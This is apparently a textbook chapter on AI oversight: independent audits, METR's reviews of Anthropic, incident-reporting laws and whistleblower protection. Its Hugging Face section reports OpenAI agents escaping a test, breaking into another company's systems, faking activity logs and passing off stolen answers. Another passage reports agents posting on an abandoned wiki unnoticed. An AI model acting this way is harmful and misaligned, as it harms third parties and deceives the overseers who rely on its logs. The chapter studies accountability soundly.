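In an *independent audit*, an outside body searches for problems, whereas reporting channels depend on someone happening to notice one and report it. Audits are therefore better at detecting problems that no single user would notice, such as finding C, the chatbot's worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect. Whether an audit leads to a fix depends a good deal on who hired the auditor and who reads the report.

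### Who chooses, who pays and who reads

Researchers can audit a product without the company's consent. They choose what to test, find their own funding and publish the results, but they usually have only the access a customer has.

A company can also commission an audit, which gives the auditor more access and the company more control. In September 2026, for instance, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

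Finally, the law can require an audit. Legislators have made very different choices about who picks the auditor and who sees the report.

| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades (no consent) | The researchers | Their institutions and funders | The product as customers get it | Anyone |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 (commissioned) | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic pays nothing | What Anthropic shares, plus brief tests | Anyone, after Anthropic's edits |
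| New York City's hiring law (required) | The employer | Usually the employer or the software's maker | Data on which applicants the software favours | Anyone, in summary |
| Gujarat's pollution audits (required) | The factory | The factory | Pollution at the factory | The state regulator |
| Gujarat's audits in a 2009–2010 experiment | Chance | A central fund | Pollution at the factory | The state regulator |

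### Gender Shades

The best-known test of whether a public audit changes products concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division at the time, but the company hadn't commissioned the study. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

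The researchers sent the companies the results before publishing them. By August 2018 all three had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
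| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the audit with leading to fairer AI systems. That is probably right, since all three named companies improved, while Amazon and Kairos, which were not tested the first time, did about as badly in 2018 as the three had at first. But the design can't prove it. Without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether their products were also improving from a worse start, and facial analysis was getting better quickly in those years. The comparison also covers only five companies and a small sample of photographs. IBM's remaining lead over Kairos comes to about 15 photographs out of 271.

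IBM had announced a much larger improvement than the researchers found. When the company tested its new version on similar photographs, the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5%, compared with 17.0% in the repeat audit. Different photographs or settings may explain part of the gap. A fix can lower the number of flagged cases without removing the behaviour, so someone independent needs to check it.

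Amazon reacted to the audit with hostility. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud computing division, said the researchers had used an old version of the product and had confused facial analysis with facial recognition. Facial analysis estimates traits such as gender, while facial recognition, which Amazon was selling to police, matches a face to a particular person. He added that Amazon had tested the latest version and found no significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. Wood was right that an error rate for one task doesn't apply to the other. But Amazon sold both, so the audit's results still mattered to customers who wanted the gender feature to work. Dozens of AI researchers signed a letter defending the audit.

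Amazon nevertheless updated its product after the results came out, as did Microsoft, according to *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit that used photographs of celebrities. In this audit, both companies' gaps between groups were smallest in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them before. The improvement therefore extended beyond the original photographs, but it may have been limited to the original task. *Saving Face* suggests that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measured. For example, if an audit showed that a chatbot gave worse medical advice in a dialect, its maker might fix the medical advice and leave the legal advice unchanged.

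These companies also had an easy decision. More photographs of darker-skinned women would fix much of the problem, and no customer wanted the errors. The audit raised p, the chance of exposure, and a fix would lose the companies little or no revenue. Finding C is similar. Gender Shades is much weaker evidence about finding B, the flattering chatbot, because a fix there would annoy satisfied users.

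### The experiment in Gujarat

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to write a favourable report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested what happens without that incentive. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

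The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of the factories, selected at random, followed new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again.
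- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so they evidently knew how to measure smoke accurately.

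The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Because factories were randomly assigned to the new rules, this is unusually good evidence that better audits change what companies do and not just what they report.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who picks the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years if its report is favourable. An honest, unfavourable report would lose the auditor $4 million. If somebody repeats one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $20 million to make honesty the more profitable choice, because 0.2 × $20 million is $4 million. Now suppose a central body assigns next year's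 auditor at random, whatever this year's report says. The auditor then has no future contract to lose, so even a small penalty is enough to make honesty more profitable.

The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and a central fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI, with a levy on developers to pay for them. Repeat checks would be harder because few organisations can audit a leading AI model, and developers would have to trust each of them with secrets. The model may also have changed before the second team arrives, so both teams would have to test the same saved version.

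In Gujarat, the law also set a limit for each pollutant, and the regulator could close a factory that exceeded it. AI auditors mostly lack such limits and enforcement. No law limits how much an AI model can flatter its users, for example. Finding C would suit a legal limit better because a second team can repeat the comparison between dialects, but someone would have to decide how large a gap to allow.

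### New York City's hiring law

New York City requires an audit similar to one for finding C, but of software that screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

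The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, for example, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

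Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so the low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke it. Under the city's rules, software counts only if its output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide that its software falls outside this definition, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

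An employer with poor results also has good reasons to stay silent. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue. Violating the city's law carries a fine of up to $500 the first time and up to $1,500 after that. Each day can count as a separate violation, but the city can fine only the violations it detects. Polinsky and Shavell's model, in which compulsory publication discourages companies from testing, fits this situation well.

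The city rarely noticed violations. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city department responsible relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and when the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

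New York hardly enforced its audit requirement, so its experience isn't fair evidence that compulsory audits fail. But the rules also differed from those in Gujarat, where factories couldn't avoid an audit by reclassifying their chimneys and a regulator received every report.

### Levels of assurance for AI developers

An audit of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to cover far more than a hiring audit, which needs only one table of data. Readers also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. In their January 2026 paper on auditing the most advanced developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this.

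At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all developers near the front of the field. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

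The level of an audit matters for questions about a developer's decisions. Researchers need only the public product to measure how much a chatbot flatters people. An auditor would need internal records and interviews with staff to learn whether managers saw the same result before the launch and went ahead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to both records and staff, in proportion to the scope and level of the audit.

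The paper's proposals on independence resemble the rules in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients, and for a government-backed body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Because models change constantly, an audit's conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

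Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or an edited version. This would protect real secrets, but unless the summary is blunt, it would also weaken the public pressure that seems to have worked in the Gender Shades audit.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. Finding B could fall under the last category. Discrimination has no separate category, so finding C would have to count as unreliable behaviour. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and could therefore gain work for their employers from these proposals. That isn't a reason to reject the proposals, but the companies that would pay for the audits may see the costs differently.

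### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is the clearest example of what a commissioned audit achieves today. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on goals their makers didn't intend) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

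Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that estimate for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. That reason will weaken as models improve. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

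Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they had to take its account of the evidence largely on trust. But that version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the published one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR said its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking the text. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto still makes published reviews less informative as a group, because readers never learn of reviews that companies block.

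METR had better terms in November for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This time it saw extensive confidential data and the private version of the report. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could say whether anything had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company's own threshold is a good thing to audit because the company has already said that crossing it matters.

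There is some evidence that these reviews lead to changes, at least in developers' written reports. METR (2026) had examined an earlier Anthropic report, from February, in which the company argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey was small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

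Preparing for an outside review can also reveal problems before the review starts. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth case in records the search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR's request evidently prompted staff to look again, though Anthropic might have found the fourth case without it.

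Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff.

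The comparison with bank supervisors seems wrong, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The charge of partiality is harder to settle. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, which a captured auditor would probably avoid. But it endorsed the company's overall conclusion in all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and outsiders can't check whether a less friendly reviewer would have done the same.

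METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally. When several competitors take part, each has less reason to fear that an audit will embarrass it alone.

An audit can also miss a problem that falls outside its scope. The public learned from Anthropic's own August report that, for about eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological or chemical weapons hadn't run on contractors' chats. The Next Web thought this was the report's most serious disclosure. METR's October and November reviews dealt with the sections on misalignment and automated research.

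### The White House deadline

Six companies will soon have outside auditors if they keep their word. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave;
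- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026 (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committees meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges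 are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The board committee could be the most useful part, because auditors would report their findings to named directors whose job is to make sure the company fixes the problems. A director who had received a written warning would also find it hard to say later that nobody told the board.

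The auditors start from a weak position. The companies will hire them, as factories did in Gujarat under the old rules, and the accord does not provide for a second team to repeat their work. Their reports go to the board, not to a regulator. The companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may begin without settled criteria. As New York found, somebody also has to check whether companies have kept their promises. The task force could do that by asking each company in January for its auditor's name, contract and terms of access.

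The accord's list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems. An auditor who checked only for those risks could give a company a clean report even if its chatbot flattered distressed users and gave worse answers to people writing in a minority dialect.

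## Disclosure rules, incident reports and whistleblower protection

Under the White House accord, an auditor's findings go to the company's board. Disclosure laws require companies to report some of this information to a regulator or the public. Whistleblower laws protect employees who pass it on themselves.

Publicity can make a fix profitable. In the earlier example with invented figures, the company did not fix finding B, the flattering chatbot, partly because exposure was unlikely. If a law made it publish how often its chatbot flatters people, its expected loss from leaving the problem unfixed would rise to almost $300 million, above the $102 million cost of the fix. Fixing finding C, the worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect, would pay too.

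The example assumes that readers care about the flattery score. If customers ignored it and exposure cost only $50 million, the company would still leave B alone. But a regulator can also use the information to open an inquiry, and an employee can cite a legal deadline in an argument with a product team. The testers who thought in April 2025 that GPT-4o was slightly off could cite only their own impressions.

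### What disclosure did in other industries

In 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) became the standard example of disclosure that works. It found that inspection scores rose, customers started to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

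*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) retested the health result with more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and the result did not hold. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same drop. The restaurants' scores did improve, but either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors could explain that. A published score for how much an AI model flatters users could likewise improve without the model flattering them less.

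Drinking water is a more encouraging case. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to report their water quality to customers every year, and the larger ones must mail the report to each customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. They estimated that the mailing rule cut total violations at the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Large and small suppliers differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't as clean as an experiment. Because households can't easily change their water supplier, the result suggests that disclosure can work through complaints and local politics even when customers don't leave. This matters for finding C because few people will abandon a chatbot over a gap they can't see in their own conversations.

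Data-breach laws reduced identity theft from breaches by only about 6%. Reducing harm was harder for these laws than for water reports, because a breach notice arrives after the theft and gives customers no way to compare companies beforehand. Most of the new AI rules resemble breach notices more than water reports, because they apply to incidents.

### What AI developers must report

The table summarises the main incident-reporting duties.

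| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
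| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Findings B and C | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if they lead to serious harm or break laws on fundamental rights |

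California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
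- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Finding A, the leak of one customer's chats to another, is also not on this list, although ordinary data breach laws cover it.

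California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can therefore enforce promises that used to be voluntary. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a report on the model. The rule may also lead developers to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

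Nobody routinely checks compliance with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news stories, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

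California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the late changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed risk assessments of models that developers use internally from the public disclosure rules. A guide by METR explains that large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of these assessments every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. Incident reports are confidential too. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the emergency office will publish only an annual report in anonymised or aggregated form. A customer choosing between two chatbots won't learn from that report which developer had an incident, so disclosure puts pressure on companies mainly through the regulator.

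New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's but starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation still postpones the report. Illinois has also enacted such rules, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI. All three states define a critical safety incident identically.

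The EU's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A model's flattery could be reportable if it contributed to a user's suicide. Poor answers in a dialect could be reportable if, for example, an employer used the model to screen applicants and it discriminated by ethnic origin. But a test showing that the model answers worse in some dialects creates no duty to report if no victim has been identified.

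The Act tells developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Reports must give the root cause and the corrective measures, while California requires little more than the date and a short description. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

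Some of these rules could still change. The EU has moved to postpone its main rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, but the delay doesn't affect the duties of general-purpose models. In the US, Congress declined to block state AI laws in 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and no federal statute has replaced California's SB 53. That law does let the state's emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own.

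### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first big test of these rules. OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed and published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know whose model was responsible.

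OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved either. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

Yet some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June responders looked into another alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. The technical report from OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. No outsider would have learned of those signals at the time. (Employees had also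 warned executives about weak monitoring, as an earlier section describes.)

The public account came out in stages. On 28 July, the day Hugging Face's fuller account appeared, OpenAI (2026) added seven bullet points to its first announcement. Fortune reported that Hugging Face's account ran to 23 pages. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, together with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

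The investigators had agreed to a narrow scope, however. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, they described the agents' behaviour in detail but wrote little about the managers' decisions, although an account of those decisions would have been more useful for judging how OpenAI handles findings.

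#### Why the law didn't apply

California's emergency office told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached much the same view in July, with more hesitation. Three of the four categories were out because they need actual injury or catastrophe. That left deception, which has several parts:

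- Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI? Perhaps, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass off stolen answers as their own work. But they may simply have used every means available.
- Did this happen outside a test designed to elicit it? Arguably yes. The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, and nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.
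- Did it show a materially increased risk of catastrophe? Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest part to satisfy, because the damage was small and nobody was hurt.

METR's investigators strengthened the case for deception when they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but their report came out 16 days after the hearing. OpenAI said it had found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, so whether the agents were deceptive is still open to argument. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, which is that a developer must report only if certain facts are true, and outsiders often can't establish those facts without a report.

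The EU's rules had a different gap, because the duty to report begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers often use their strongest models internally before release, so the rules exempt the models that most need monitoring.

#### A victim who could complain

OpenAI nonetheless disclosed the breach one day after making the connection, sooner than any of the three regimes would have required. It was slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents exchanged messages on an abandoned German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leaders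 knew weeks before the company said anything.

The two cases differ in severity, and a company may reasonably take longer to disclose an event that hurt nobody. But they also differ in how likely the event was to come out anyway. Hugging Face had already published and gone to law enforcement, and it held evidence pointing to OpenAI's systems, so silence would have been difficult and dangerous for OpenAI. The wiki had no active owner to complain. On this evidence, a reporting law would do the most good where there is no victim who would notice and complain, as is usually the case with findings B and C.

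OpenAI filed a report about the wiki with the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report. No one has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy, given that the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

#### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter rule would also bind its competitors, so supporting one puts OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than disclosing more by itself. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the breach.

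After the wiki story, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. It disclosed six incidents that day, the first under the new system. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

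The framework fills part of the gap in the law because it applies even when nobody has been hurt. It also reflects a change in how OpenAI classifies these events. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment. The software industry had long-established habits for disclosing security issues but almost none for disclosing misalignment. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which incidents qualify and can withdraw the framework.

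Arnold and Llerena want the law to require developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or expose failures of safety and security, whether or not any harm follows. A developer in the middle of an emergency could send a short notice and fill in the details later. Regulators would be able to investigate and adjust the rules. They could also let companies combine or anonymise some reports, so that companies aren't punished for looking for problems.

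A wider duty would produce more reports, and the emergency office has said SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Thousands of minor reports could overwhelm the office, as AI-written submissions have overwhelmed some bug bounty teams. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping each report brief, which seems reasonable as long as someone at the agency can tell which ones matter. Even a broad incident law wouldn't suit B and C, though, because flattery and dialect gaps are constant properties of a model. A yearly published test, like the water reports, would suit them better.

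### Employees who speak out

Any reporting law depends on someone inside the company recognising an event and being willing to report it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, 7%. Journalists and industry-specific regulators each exposed 13%.

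In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The study covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed. Fraud is also plainly illegal, while offering a chatbot that flatters its users usually isn't. An AI researcher with doubts about a product therefore faces the same risks with a weaker legal case.

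#### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI released most former staff from the agreement and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

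That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
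- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious, because companies have secrets worth keeping, including some that would help an attacker. The letter acknowledged this and asked for public disclosure only where no adequate process existed. In July 2024, whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

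#### What the law protects now

California's SB 53 grants part of what the letter asked for. A frontier developer can't punish a protected employee for reporting a danger, or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

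The protection covers few people, however. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes how late amendments narrowed it. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents qualify, and legislators removed contractors altogether. An engineer on a product team who stumbles on a dangerous result may get nothing from SB 53. The subject must be a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself, which excludes B and C. (California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes the employer has broken a law, so it might help someone who reported illegal discrimination.)

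Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the employee tells. The law covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. That list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. The safety researcher Tomek Korbak says he was told that OpenAI fired him over his contact with METR, an outside evaluator. Even if that was the reason, SB 53 doesn't in itself protect talking to METR. A law meant to strengthen outside audits would need to add auditors to the list.

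The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. A worker may go public if a report to the authorities has brought no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if the public is in imminent danger. But the worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has broken EU law. The directive also gives little help to researchers in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

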